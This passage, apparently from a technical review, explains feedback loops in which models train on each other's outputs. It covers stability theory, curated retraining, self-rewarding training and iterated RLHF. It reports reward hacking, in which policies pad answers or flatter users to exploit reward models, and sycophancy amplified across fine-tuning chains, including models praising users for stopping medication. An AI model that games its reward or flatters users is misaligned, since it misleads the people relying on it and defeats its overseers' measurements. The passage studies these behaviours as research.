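D = [0, 0.5; 1.4, 0]

with the semicolon separating the rows. A deviation that goes around the loop takes two rounds and returns multiplied by at most 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. The spectral radius is √0.7 ≈ 0.84, and the theorem guarantees stability. If each model trains only on its own output, D has 0.5 and 1.4 on its diagonal, the spectral radius is 1.4, and there is no guarantee.

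The second arrangement may still be stable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The previous section's calculation for a single model showed that, with unlimited samples, a model trained on real data and its own output has multipliers below 1 for every finite λ. Its β can still be 1.4, because β compares the model's sensitivity in the most sensitive direction with its curvature in the flattest one. Large neural networks have almost no curvature in their flattest directions, so the theorem will rarely establish that a real system is stable.

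The cycle gain of a closed path is the average amplification around it, calculated as the geometric mean of the entries of D along the path. It is 0.84 for the path between the two models above. A cycle with a factor of 0.9 at each step has a gain of 0.9 whether it passes through two models or ten. Wei and colleagues prove that ρ(D) is at least as large as the largest cycle gain, so a single cycle with a gain of 1 or more voids the guarantee, even if every other cycle has a gain below 1.

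Several weak cycles can together make the system unstable, so checking each cycle separately is not enough. If the two models have factors of 0.5 and 1.6 and each draws half its synthetic data from itself and half from the other, no cycle has a gain above 0.8, but ρ(D) is 1.05.

Wei and colleagues illustrate the gap between the stability condition and actual stability with a linear system of four models that can be solved exactly. Deviations in one model are magnified 1.8 times when they reach the models trained on its outputs, while deviations in the other three keep their original size. The table shows how the system behaves when the models are connected in four different ways.

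| Network | Spectral radius at 50% synthetic data | Bound from D | Synthetic share at which stability is lost | Share up to which D guarantees stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model isolated | 0.900 | 0.900 | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Weakly linked ring | 0.606 | 0.700 | 82.5% | 71.4% |
| Strongly linked ring | 0.582 | 0.674 | 86.0% | 74.2% |
| All connected | 0.600 | 0.900 | 83.3% | 55.6% |

Connecting the models helps here because it dilutes the sensitive one. When every model trains equally on the outputs of all four, the multiplier depends on their average sensitivity, which is 1.2. The bound doesn't reflect this dilution because it is calculated as if every supplier were as sensitive as the most sensitive one. Looking for a single dangerous cycle would also be misleading, because the largest cycle gain in that network is only 0.225, a quarter of the bound.

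*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) also represents the models as a directed graph and proves that the graph's structure determines which individual models collapse.

### Experiments with image models and clusters

Wei and colleagues tested whether the connections between models matter in practice by retraining two diffusion models and two flow-matching models, which learn to transport random noise into images, on CIFAR-10. In each round, every model generated 10,000 images and then trained on a mixture of 10,000 real and synthetic images. Image quality fell as the synthetic share rose in all four networks of models. Networks with the same synthetic share but different connections deteriorated differently.

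The same study also used a simpler dataset of eight tight clusters of points, spaced evenly around a circle of radius 2. Results were averaged over three runs. One of the four models was a GAN, which learns by trying to fool a second neural network, and it was unstable even when nearly isolated from the other models. When the GAN was directly part of strong cycles, all four models ended up further from the real data, and their results varied more between runs. The damage was smaller in a similarly shaped network of models that involved the GAN less.

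This is decent evidence that one unreliable supplier can harm its consumers. The evidence on cycle length is mixed: a shorter cycle was associated with less deterioration on CIFAR-10 but sometimes with more on the clusters. Neither experiment tests the threshold ρ(D) = 1. Doing so would require estimating α, L and M for each neural network.

### How mixing makes models alike

When models have different real data, the fixed point of the network generally differs from what each model would learn alone. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the real data would lead one model to the value 1 and another to −1. Each model uses equal amounts of real data and the other's output, so

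θ₁′ = (1 + θ₂)/2 and θ₂′ = (−1 + θ₁)/2

The fixed point is (1/3, −1/3). The spectral radius there is 0.5, so the loop is comfortably stable, but it removes two thirds of the difference between the models. With nine units of synthetic data per unit of real data, the models would settle at about 0.05 and −0.05.

Wei and colleagues measure diversity as the variance, across models, of the average features of their outputs. If influence is symmetric, all models use the same λ and each reproduces the average features of its training mixture, then at a fixed point

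output diversity ≤ real-data diversity / (1 + λμ₂)²

Here μ₂ is the algebraic connectivity of the network, which is close to zero when the network is made up of groups with few links between them. In the two-model example, μ₂ = 2 and λ = 1, so the variance falls to one ninth, which matches the change from ±1 to ±1/3. If two groups of models each take 5% of their synthetic data from the other group, μ₂ is 0.1, and at λ = 1 the variance between the groups falls by only 17%. If the models within a group share their output equally, the variance among them falls by three quarters.

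Results from image experiments with uneven data were consistent with this. One model had data from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the others had two or three classes each. Diversity generally fell faster with more synthetic data and with denser connections. The exception was the isolated models, which stayed different at high synthetic shares because each deteriorated in its own way. A high diversity score can therefore indicate failure rather than useful specialization.

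Becoming more alike can also help models with tasks outside their own private data. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) fine-tuned three small language models, each on a different private set of questions: general science, grade-school science or grade-school mathematics. The models then trained for 15 generations on mixtures that included one another's outputs. Without sharing, one model's loss on another's task was about 3, compared with about 2 for the model fine-tuned on that task. When half the data were synthetic, both models' losses on the task were about 2. The paper's linear theory has its own spectral-radius condition and shows that a model can learn about features missing from its real data if another model's private data cover them.

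### Errors that all the models share

Training models on each other's outputs corrects their disagreements but not an error they all make, as with the model and its scorer in the first section. If Gaussian models with the same setup train on a common pool of data, their differences vanish in one round, but their shared error shrinks no faster than a single model's would. If the pool contains no real data, any constant bias introduced each round accumulates in the shared error.

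In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) retrained eight language models for five generations. In each generation, the models wrote a pool of 2,100 short texts, and Liu and Han trained each original base model on the whole pool. The rate of common function words, such as "the" and "of", fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words. The models moved in nearly the same direction, and none began repeating itself.

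The effect came mainly from the sampling settings, which penalized words a text had already used. Without those penalties, the rate started at 302 and rose instead, and the models began to repeat themselves.

Giving one model, Phi-2, a larger share of the pool did not pull the others closer to its writing than an equal share did. When Phi-2 wrote 90% of the pool, the group's drift lagged about two and a half generations behind that of a group with equal shares. Phi-2 hardly drifted, which probably slowed the others' drift. Human text also slowed the drift. Compared with a pool that was half Phi-2's, one that was a quarter human text reduced the drift by 20%, and one that was half human text reduced it by 42%.

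Whether Liu and Han found the models becoming more alike depended on the text encoder, a network that turns texts into points so that their distances can be compared. The spread between models fell from 101 to 21 with one encoder but barely changed with another. Both encoders showed the models drifting in the same direction, so that result is more secure. Each generation restarted from the original base models, so the experiment provides little evidence about influence that builds up in a model's weights.

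### Growth before decay

Small deviations can grow for a while even when the spectral radius is below 1. Take the matrix for the two models that train only on each other, and treat it as the Jacobian itself rather than as a bound:

d₁′ = 0.5d₂
d₂′ = 1.4d₁

If the first model starts with a deviation of 1, the second has a deviation of 1.4 in the next round, and the first then has 0.7. The next two values are 0.98 and 0.49. If the second model starts with the deviation of 1 instead, the first has 0.5 in the next round, the second then has 0.7, and the deviation never exceeds its starting size.

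Deviations can grow more in longer chains. In a ring of four models with factors of 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 0.2, a deviation can reach 2.7 times its original size before the last model shrinks it to 0.55 times. The loop is stable, with a spectral radius of 0.86, but someone who watched only the first three rounds would conclude that it was unstable.

A temporary rise can become permanent if it carries the models out of the region where the linear analysis holds. For example, adding a cubic term to the first equation gives d₁′ = 0.5d₂ + 0.5d₂³ and leaves the Jacobian at zero unchanged. A deviation of 0.5 in the second model still dies out, but the same deviation in the first model grows. It becomes 0.7 in the second model, where the cubic term matters more, and returns to the first as 0.52. At two-round intervals after that, the first model's deviation is 0.56, 0.63 and 0.79, and it keeps growing.

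Temporary growth depends partly on the units. If the second model's deviation is measured in units 1.67 times as large, both factors become 0.84 and the growth disappears. The proof by Wei and colleagues uses a similar change of scale to find a neighborhood in which the loop contracts. But changing the units doesn't move the edge of the basin, so a deviation of 0.5 in the first model still escapes.

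### From stability to chaos

Learners can also influence one another through an outcome they all try to predict. For example, several hedge funds may forecast a price and move it by trading on their forecasts. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) extends the single-learner setting of Perdomo and colleagues to this case. In its model, each learner i pushes the outcome against its own prediction with strength λᵢ, and the total influence is L = Σλᵢ. These symbols are unrelated to the data ratio λ and smoothness constant L used above.

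Each learner repeatedly adjusts its model by exponentiated gradient descent, with a learning rate η that sets the step size. Piliouras and Yu prove that, for fixed influences and small enough learning rates, the learners converge to the one stable set of models from any start that gives every feature some weight. The proof of this global result needs some technical conditions and uses a Lyapunov function for the continuous-time version of the process.

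With two input features and identical learners, a single number describes the state: the weight p that each learner places on the first feature. One round gives

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)e^{u(p − v)})

where v is the resting value and u is the strength of the correction. In their simulated example, v = 0.7 and u = 20η(1 + L). Differentiating at p = v gives the multiplier 1 − uv(1 − v), which here is 1 − 0.21u.

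The instability comes from overcorrection. Suppose each learner has an influence of 1 and a learning rate of 0.05. A single learner has a multiplier of 0.58 and approaches 0.7 smoothly. Each additional learner moves the outcome further in response to the same error, and none takes smaller steps to compensate. With eight learners the multiplier is −0.89, so the outcome overshoots 0.7 by less each time. With nine it is −1.10, so each overshoot is larger than the last.

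With fourteen learners the multiplier is −2.15, and Piliouras and Yu's simulation is chaotic. From a start of 0.2, the weight goes to 0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47 and 0.96. It never settles, but it can't grow without bound because it must stay between 0 and 1. The resting value of 0.7 still exists and remains the best choice for every learner.

Their chaos theorem covers the case where the learning rate is fixed and the total influence grows. Above some threshold, the loop has cycles of every length. It also has an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close and separate again. Since η and 1 + L are multiplied together in u, raising the learning rate strengthens the correction in the same way. In the fourteen-learner example, lowering the rate from 0.05 to 0.03 brings the multiplier back to −0.9.

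Chaos of this kind is less likely when language models simply imitate one another's text, because if one model overuses a phrase, the next tends to overuse it too rather than underuse it. Developers could overcorrect, however, if they act against faults they find in shared data. If three developers each add enough text to cancel the same error, the shared data ends up with twice the original error in the opposite direction.

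## Training on the outputs that a scorer prefers

In the loops described so far, each model trained on whatever its suppliers had produced. In practice, people usually select which outputs to keep. The image generator Midjourney shows users four pictures for each request, and JourneyDB, a dataset for training other models, contains pictures that users chose to enlarge. AI companies also select outputs deliberately, using human raters or scoring models.

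Selection pushes every generation towards outputs that the scorer rates highly, so a weak preference can have a large effect over many rounds. The size of the effect depends on the scorer, which can be a fixed outside preference, the model's own confidence, or a second model that developers retrain as the first one changes.

### A fixed outside preference

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyzed a loop in which the preference never changes. In each round, the current model p produces K candidates, and a curator picks one of them. The chance of picking candidate x is proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is the reward that the curator assigns to x. This is the Bradley–Terry rule, a standard model of human choice. The next model learns the distribution of the picked outputs exactly. When K is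 large, the loop map is

p′(x) = p(x) e^r(x) / E_p[e^r]

Each round therefore multiplies the probability of each output by e^r, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. Biologists use the same equation for natural selection, with e^r as the fitness of a type.

Suppose that a model gives polite and blunt answers equally often, and that polite answers get a reward 0.1 higher. A curator who compared one of each would pick the polite answer 52.5% of the time, and it would take about 1,600 comparisons to distinguish this preference from a coin toss. But if the curator picks from a very large number of candidates, each round of training on the picks multiplies the odds of a polite answer by e^0.1 = 1.105. After 50 rounds, the odds are 148 to 1, and 99.3% of answers are polite. The odds grow more slowly with fewer candidates, about 43-fold over 50 rounds if the curator picks from four and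 12-fold if the curator picks from two.

The average reward rises because the curator has differences to select from. Under the large-K map, the new average of e^r is

E′[e^r] = E[e^r] + Var[e^r] / E[e^r]

so the gain in each round is proportional to the variance. Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar inequality for any K of at least 2. Since the reward has a maximum, the gains must have a finite sum, and so must the variances. The variance therefore goes to zero, and the model ends up producing only outputs with the highest reward.

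The variance can rise for a long time before it falls. If 1% of answers are polite at the start, the variance rises for 46 rounds, until half the answers are polite, and then starts to fall. Someone who tracked diversity over only the first 40 rounds would see it increase, even though the loop eventually removes it.

Ferbach and colleagues also identify the fixed points, which are all the distributions whose outputs share a single reward value. A model that gives only blunt answers is at an unstable fixed point, because any small share of polite answers would grow with a multiplier of 1.105. A model that gives only polite answers is at a stable one, because blunt answers would shrink with a multiplier of 0.905. Between two outputs with equal rewards, the multiplier is 1 (neutral stability), so the curator favors neither, and the top-scoring outputs keep the relative proportions they had in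 the first model. With finite samples, those proportions would drift randomly, as in unfiltered retraining.

Zhao and colleagues extend the convergence result to curators whose preferences vary and include random noise. When the noise is zero, their limit matches that of Ferbach and colleagues. Both results require the first model to have some chance of producing a top-scoring output, because selection can't favor outputs that never appear.

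Curation over many rounds is mathematically equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model to maximize a reward r learned from human choices, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model p₀. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The model that best meets this objective is proportional to p₀e^(r/τ). After t rounds of curation with many candidates, the model is proportional to p₀e^(tr), which is the same solution with τ = 1/t. A community that keeps reposting its favorite outputs is therefore in effect running RLHF with a penalty that weakens every round, even if nobody intends to train a model on human preferences.

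### How a neutral-looking score creates a bias

Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory by retraining an image generator on its own filtered outputs for ten rounds. They started with a model trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. In each round, they generated 50,000 images with the model and kept 2,500, using simulated choices based on an image classifier's scores.

When the score was the classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the generator collapsed towards airplanes, as expected. A second score was the classifier's confidence in its top-ranked class. Although this score isn't tied to any particular class, the class proportions became steadily more uneven. This is probably because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, so their average rewards differ slightly, and selection compounds these differences like the 0.1 in the example above.

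This is a practical problem for developers who filter data by "quality", because they would have to check the filter for small correlations with every trait they care about, including traits it was never meant to measure. Ferbach and colleagues cite a warning in one image-rating dataset's documentation that its raters were mostly Western, educated and wealthy.

### Limiting the drift with real data

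If each training set contains λ units of curated outputs per unit of real data, the curated share is s = λ/(1+λ) and the loop map becomes

p′ = (1 − s) p_real + s × (curated version of p)

The distribution of real outputs is no longer a fixed point, unless the curator scores all real outputs equally. The loop can still be stable, but it settles at a distribution that favors outputs the curator scores highly.

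Real data limit the bias but don't remove it. In the example of polite and blunt answers, suppose the real data contain equal numbers of each and K is large. The share of polite answers then settles at 52.5% when half the training data are curated outputs, at 69% when 90% are, and at 95% when 99% are. With no real data, it goes to 100%.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that if s is below 1/K, no output ever becomes more than 1/(1 − λ(K−1)) times as common as it is in the real data. For four candidates and λ = 0.2, the limit is 2.5 times. The result gets weaker as K grows, and for large K it covers almost no practical mixture. But the loop map implies that, for any K, each output keeps at least a fraction 1 − s of its frequency in the real data. If 10% of the training data are real, no output becomes more than ten times rarer than it is in the real data.

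In the image experiment, a mixture with one third curated images kept the class proportions roughly even, and the average reward rose before leveling off. The theorem's upper limit applies to that mixture only if the curator chooses between two candidates. The filter kept one image in twenty, so the theorem is probably pessimistic. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), which studies retraining with several different preferences, also describes real data as only a partial remedy for lost diversity.

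### Two curators

Companies filter outputs before they train on them, and the public then chooses which of the new model's outputs to share. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, model this as a loop with two Bradley–Terry filters, one for the model's owner and one for the public. They assume that the original data become a negligible share of the training pool, and find three possible outcomes:

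- If the owner and the public have the same favorite outputs, only those survive. Agreement makes diversity disappear faster.
- If their favorites overlap, only the outputs in the overlap survive. Anything that is a favorite of just one side disappears.
- If their favorites don't overlap, the owner's favorites survive, and the public's preferences only determine which of them.

The last outcome is less certain than the other two because it depends on how the public's choices re-enter training. In the idealized equations of Falahati and colleagues, each new model equals the owner's selection from the previous model. Suppose instead that each model learns from outputs that have passed both the owner's and the public's filters, with each filter choosing from many candidates. Each round then multiplies probabilities by e^(r_owner) and e^(r_public), in either order, so the outputs with the highest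 total reward survive. If the owner and the public give output A rewards of 1 and 0, B rewards of 0 and 1, and C rewards of 0.8 and 0.8, then C survives although it is neither side's favorite.

In an experiment with GPT-2, a small language model, text lengths settled at around four words. The public preferred five to six words, but the paper gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. Four words would be a compromise under the first range but within the owner's preference under the second, so the experiment is inconclusive.

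Falahati and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem. When the two sides have different favorites, no loop of this kind can have all three of the following properties:

- Full coverage: outputs that only one side favors keep a positive share on both sides.
- Symmetric influence: swapping the owner's and the public's preferences leaves the result unchanged.
- Independence from the start: any two initial models that can produce every output lead to the same result.

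The theorem concerns loops in which model outputs displace the original data. Adding a constant share of fresh real data violates that assumption, and the lower limit above then ensures that the loop preserves some of every output that exists in the real world. The theorem is therefore a good reason to keep real data in the loop, but weaker evidence that developers must always give up one of the three properties.

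### A model that scores its own answers

In self-rewarding training, a model scores its own outputs. This is cheap and doesn't depend on human raters, who may be unable to judge answers better than their own. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how such a loop can improve a model without outside feedback.

In their version, the reward for an answer y to a prompt is log π(y), the log-probability that the current model π gives to that answer. The next model maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model:

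E_π′[log π(y)] − (1/β) KL(π′ ‖ π)

Setting the derivative with respect to each π′(y) to zero, while keeping the total probability at 1, gives

log π′(y) = log π(y) + β log π(y) + constant

so π′ is proportional to π^(1+β). For two possible answers, the log-odds are multiplied by 1 + β every round. A fixed outside preference adds the same amount to the log-odds each round, whereas self-scoring amplifies whatever lead already exists.

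Suppose a question has two possible answers, with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, and β = 0.5. The table shows two models going through this loop. The correct answer starts with probability 0.55 in Model 1 and 0.45 in Model 2.

| Round | Model 1: probability of correct answer | Model 2: probability of correct answer | 1 / probability of top answer, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.82 |
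| 2 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 0.99999 | 0.00001 | 1.00 |

The even split is an unstable fixed point with a multiplier of 1.5, and it separates the basins of attraction of the two states in which the model always gives the same answer. Convergence within each basin is very fast. The loop map does not depend on whether an answer is correct, so correctness cannot affect which basin the model is in.

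The last column is what Fu and colleagues call the policy condition number. In general, it is

κ = E[1 / π(y*)]

where y* is the model's own most likely answer to a prompt and the average is over prompts. (This κ is unrelated to the sensitivity of the data discussed earlier.) A value of 1 means that the model is certain of every answer. If the model chooses almost evenly between M answers, κ is close to M. Long answers can make κ enormous. A model that gives at most 90% probability to the next word can give at most 0.9¹⁰⁰ to a particular 100-word answer, so κ is at least 38,000.

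A large κ makes a single update unreliable. Fu and colleagues construct a hard case in which, after one round with n samples, the share of prompts where the top answer has a probability of at most 1/2 is at least about √(κ₀/n), where κ₀ is the starting value. With more rounds, they argue, the influence of the start fades:

κ_T ≤ U + qᵀ(κ₀ − U)

Here T is the number of rounds, U is a resting value, and q is roughly 1/(1 + √(nc)), where c is the lowest probability that the model gives its top answer to any prompt in any round. If n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, each round would reduce the excess of κ over U to about one eleventh of its previous size. Fu and colleagues call this a contraction mapping and say it is why self-rewarding works.

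### What the self-rewarding guarantee covers

The contraction applies only to κ. In the table, both models have the same κ throughout, and it falls smoothly to 1, but the gap between their probabilities for the correct answer grows from 0.10 to 0.64 after five rounds and to almost 1 after ten. A contraction in the usual sense would bring the two models closer together. κ measures uncertainty, so it can fall even when a model is becoming sure of a wrong answer.

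The main theorem in the paper is about the same quantity. With high probability, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top answer a probability of at most 1 − δ is below

(1 / γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

where γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. No term depends on whether the top answer is right.

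The initial model's influence also fades less than the formula suggests. The definition of c includes round 0, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. The second term in the brackets is therefore never larger than the first, and further rounds can at most halve the bound that holds after one round. The remaining term still depends on the initial model through c. A version of the theorem that defined c only over later rounds might show a larger benefit, but it would need a separate argument that c does not stay small.

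A single round can also be more drastic than in the table. In the proof, β multiplies the penalty, so the exponent is 1 + 1/β, and the theorem requires β to be at most about 1/√n. For n = 10,000, the exponent is at least about 101, and one exact update would reduce the 0.45 answer's probability to less than one in 100 million.

Fu and colleagues have a reasonable case that this process is useful. They acknowledge that the early rounds aim for internal consistency rather than fit to an outside preference. If a model's top answer is usually right, making the model more consistent also makes it more accurate. For example, if a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.55 on every question in a two-answer test, and that answer is correct on 80% of questions, a random sample from the model would be correct 53% of the time. After ten rounds of self-scoring, it would be correct 80% of the time,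 even though the model had learned no new facts. Such gains would appear early and then level off, as Fu and colleagues note happened in earlier experiments. They also cite evidence that log-probability rewards can outperform trained reward models on reasoning tasks.

The 80% is a maximum, however, and differences in wording can lower the result. Log-probability rewards the exact text rather than its meaning. Suppose a model gives a correct answer in two different wordings, each with a probability of 0.3, and a wrong answer in one wording with a probability of 0.4. The model is right 60% of the time at first, but with β = 0.5, the probability of the wrong answer reaches 82% after five rounds. Methods that count votes for each final answer avoid this problem.

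Experiments have found the same dependence on the starting point. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) cites work in which rewards without labels pushed a model towards its initial majority answer. The paper recommends checking any gains from such rewards across several models. Its own theory, like the example in the table, treats one problem at a time.

That simplification leaves out a second kind of failure. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), a model trained on many problems at once, so that changes on one problem affected the others. With few problems, self-scoring only made the model more confident in its answer to each. Above a threshold number of problems, the model's score for itself rose to its maximum while its accuracy fell to chance, because it gave the same answer to every problem. Near the threshold, some runs collapsed and others with identical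 settings did not, as expected at the edge of a basin. The outcome was decided early in training. Models that started out confident never collapsed, but they also never changed an answer, so self-scoring didn't correct any of their mistakes.

Retraining a model on its own answers can make it overconfident, and accuracy tests can miss this. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) retrained a model on its own answers to 3,000 questions for six rounds and measured its confidence on 600 multiple-choice questions. The model became more confident even though no explicit reward favored confident answers. Most of the effect came from training on each generated answer twice, and the rest came from a sampling rule that excludes unlikely words. Selecting the model's most confident answers for training made its overconfidence worse, although that result comes from a single run.

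Fu and colleagues prove their results only for finite sets of models and for linear softmax models, and they acknowledge that these are much simpler than modern language models. Their reward also doesn't cover self-rewarding models that read an answer and then judge it. When judging, such a model might use knowledge that it failed to use when writing the answer. This would add information, at least until the model learned to write answers that it rates highly.

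### A reward model that developers retrain

In standard RLHF, the scorer is a separate reward model, which developers train to predict people's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimize the main model, called the policy, to get high scores. If they optimize too hard, the result is reward over-optimization, in which the policy produces answers that the reward model overrates, and scores keep rising while true quality falls. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that earlier work found that the gap between the score and the true reward grows predictably with the strength of optimization.

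Iterated RLHF tries to close this gap by collecting new comparisons on the latest policy's answers, retraining the reward model and optimizing again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of this loop with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 million or 160 million. They replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters, which let them measure the true reward exactly. In each round, the gold model labeled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. They repeated almost every setup with eight random seeds and tested the policies on 2,000 unseen instructions.

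They compared three design choices, each about what to carry over from earlier rounds.

| Carried over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison data | Only the newest, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Keeping everything gave the highest true reward |
| Reward models | Only the newest, a combination of all their scores, or an average of their weights | Little difference for small reward models; combining scores worked much better with larger ones |
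| Starting policy | The original, the latest, or a blend of the two | Restarting from the original was the most robust |

After a single round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats. After four rounds with the policy restarted each time, the true reward stayed positive even at large divergences with every data option Wolf and colleagues used. Keeping all the comparisons helped most between 50 and 200 nats. For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four.

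The choice of starting policy mattered most after over-optimization had already occurred. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimized again in the second round, and their average true reward did not exceed zero in the third or fourth, even though the reward model had been retrained on their mistakes. Blending the latest policy with its own starting point gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

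One reason to restart from the original policy each round is that over-optimized policies lose variety. If a policy almost never produces good answers, even an accurate reward model has few to reward. Restarting removes this problem because damage to the policy's weights doesn't carry over to the next round. The multiplier for such damage is in effect 0, and only the data and the reward models connect one round to the next. However, the policy also loses whatever it had learned and must relearn it each time.

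### One system chasing another

The policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, and the reward model then trains on those answers. Whether this cycle ends depends partly on what the reward model retains from earlier training.

Suppose that a policy can inflate its score by padding its answers or by flattering the user, and that a reward model penalizes a trick only if its training data include labeled examples of it. The first policy pads. The second reward model trains on those padded answers and penalizes padding, so the second policy flatters. If the third reward model trains from scratch on only the newest answers, its data include flattery but no padding, so the third policy pads again and the loop never settles. If the third reward model trains on all the answers so far, it penalizes both tricks and the cycle ends. But if there were a hundred tricks and each round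 added examples of only one new trick, at least 96 would remain unpenalized after four rounds.

This example may explain why keeping all the data helped and why some over-optimization remained. But it exaggerates the danger of using only the newest data, since Wolf and colleagues found that even this narrowed the gap between the reward model and the true reward over four rounds. Real answers probably contain several tricks at once, so a reward model can learn about more than one per round.

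A Jacobian cannot describe how the policy jumps from one way of exploiting the reward model to another, because the loop map has no derivative at those jumps. Wolf and colleagues instead relate iterated RLHF to performative prediction, where repeated retraining converges if the data depend weakly enough on the model. They conclude that RLHF generally fails this condition, since a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the best policy.

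This effect could be large in the experiment, which used a penalty weight τ of 0.0001. For a fully optimized policy, the odds between two answers depend on e^(Δr/τ), where Δr is the difference between their scores. A change of 0.001 in that difference changes the odds by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The policies trained for only 6,000 steps, so they presumably stopped far short of this optimum. Limited optimization may therefore have helped keep the loop stable, and more powerful training could remove that protection.

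### Later tests of iterated RLHF

In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a bias in a policy's answers grew about as much in the second and third rounds as in the first. Retraining on fresh GPT-4.1 labels substantially suppressed that growth only in the fifth round, and it somewhat reduced the quality of the answers.

A longer experiment used a policy more than twice as large as the one Wolf and colleagues studied. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that ordinary RLHF treats the reward model as fixed when it is not. The policy's answers become training data for the next reward model, so each update to the policy also changes future scores. They derive the missing term and show that it would discourage the policy from exploiting errors. In a simplified form, it adds the following correction to the score r of an answer with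 true value U:

−(r − U) × ‖∇r‖²

The last factor measures how much training on this answer would change its score. An overrated answer therefore gets a penalty, and the penalty is larger if the reward model is likely to correct the mistake soon. Since U is unknown in practice, Gauthier and colleagues also propose a version that uses the difference between two successive reward models. If an answer's score has just fallen, this version lowers it further, on the assumption that the score is still too high.

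In a simulation with a small neural network as the reward model, the ordinary policy first moved towards the best answer and then drifted away from it over 4,000 rounds. With the correction based on true values, the policy reached the best answer. Drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger reward model could also substantially improve the ordinary method. The drift may therefore be due partly to the quality of the scorer, and not only to the short-sightedness of the policy.

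Gauthier and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, for 500 rounds. In each round, the policy generated eight answers and trained on the one with the best score. A frozen model of the same size simulated human preferences. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged the final policies' answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the version with access to the simulated preferences beat ordinary RLHF in 63.2% of comparisons. The version that used only successive reward models won 54.6%, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties.

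The second figure is the one that matters in practice, and it is only modest evidence that foresight helps. The first version had more information when it selected answers, so its advantage doesn't come from foresight alone. Both figures also compare final policies with each other, so they don't show whether ordinary RLHF had become worse over the 500 rounds.

Differences in loop design may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about whether retraining the reward model corrects errors or reinforces them. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting the policy every round and keeping all the comparison data. In the simulation that drifted, the policy continued from round to round, and the reward model trained on a buffer of only 50 recent samples. Four rounds are also too few to rule out a slow drift. Running the more robust design for several hundred rounds would show whether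 it stays stable or fails later.

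## Traits passed on through repeated fine-tuning

A tendency such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) can pass from one model to the next even if no scorer favors it. If each model trains on its predecessor's answers, the tendency is already in the data. Whether it then fades, persists or grows depends on the training method and on whether each new model starts from a clean base or from its predecessor's weights.

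### Seven traits over repeated cycles

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits and trained chains of successors on their outputs. (An idempotent operation changes nothing when repeated.) The traits were sycophancy, misalignment (here, a habit of giving reckless advice), misanthropy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, a mystical tone and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. Roe and colleagues compared three training methods:

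- In supervised fine-tuning, a chat model learns to reproduce its predecessor's answers to questions about personal dilemmas.
- In synthetic document fine-tuning, the model learns from free-form documents that its predecessor wrote.
- In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns from pairs of answers, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, as if users always preferred the newer model.

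GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 test prompts per trait, rating each answer from 1 to 100 for the trait. A run counted as amplifying if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than that of the seed model, the first model trained to have the trait.

With the first two methods, each cycle normally restarted from the original model, and traits mostly persisted or decayed. Traits grew in only 12 of 270 document runs: five for the mystical tone, five for Nvidia and two for misalignment. Growth depended on small details. In supervised fine-tuning, superstitious optimism grew when the seed model had trained on 24 examples and each later cycle used 30 or 40. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Larger samples made traits more persistent without making them grow, and the mystical tone survived for at least 20 cycles.

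Sycophancy followed the same pattern. It grew in a few supervised runs, and the resulting models praised users for plans such as stopping their medication. When Roe and colleagues repeated the setups in which it had grown, using the same seed models but new random choices, it grew in 5 of 40 runs. When they retrained the seed models too, it grew in none of 40. They did not test sycophancy under DPO, but they call it a natural candidate for growth there because users may consistently prefer agreeable answers.

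Across all the traits in these repetitions, 43 of 170 runs with the original seed models amplified the trait, compared with 1 of 170 runs with retrained ones. The second figure is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because retrained seed models often failed to acquire the trait at all and so had nothing to amplify. For hopelessness, 36 of 60 runs with the original seed models amplified the trait, which suggests that those models were already in the basin of attraction of an extreme state.

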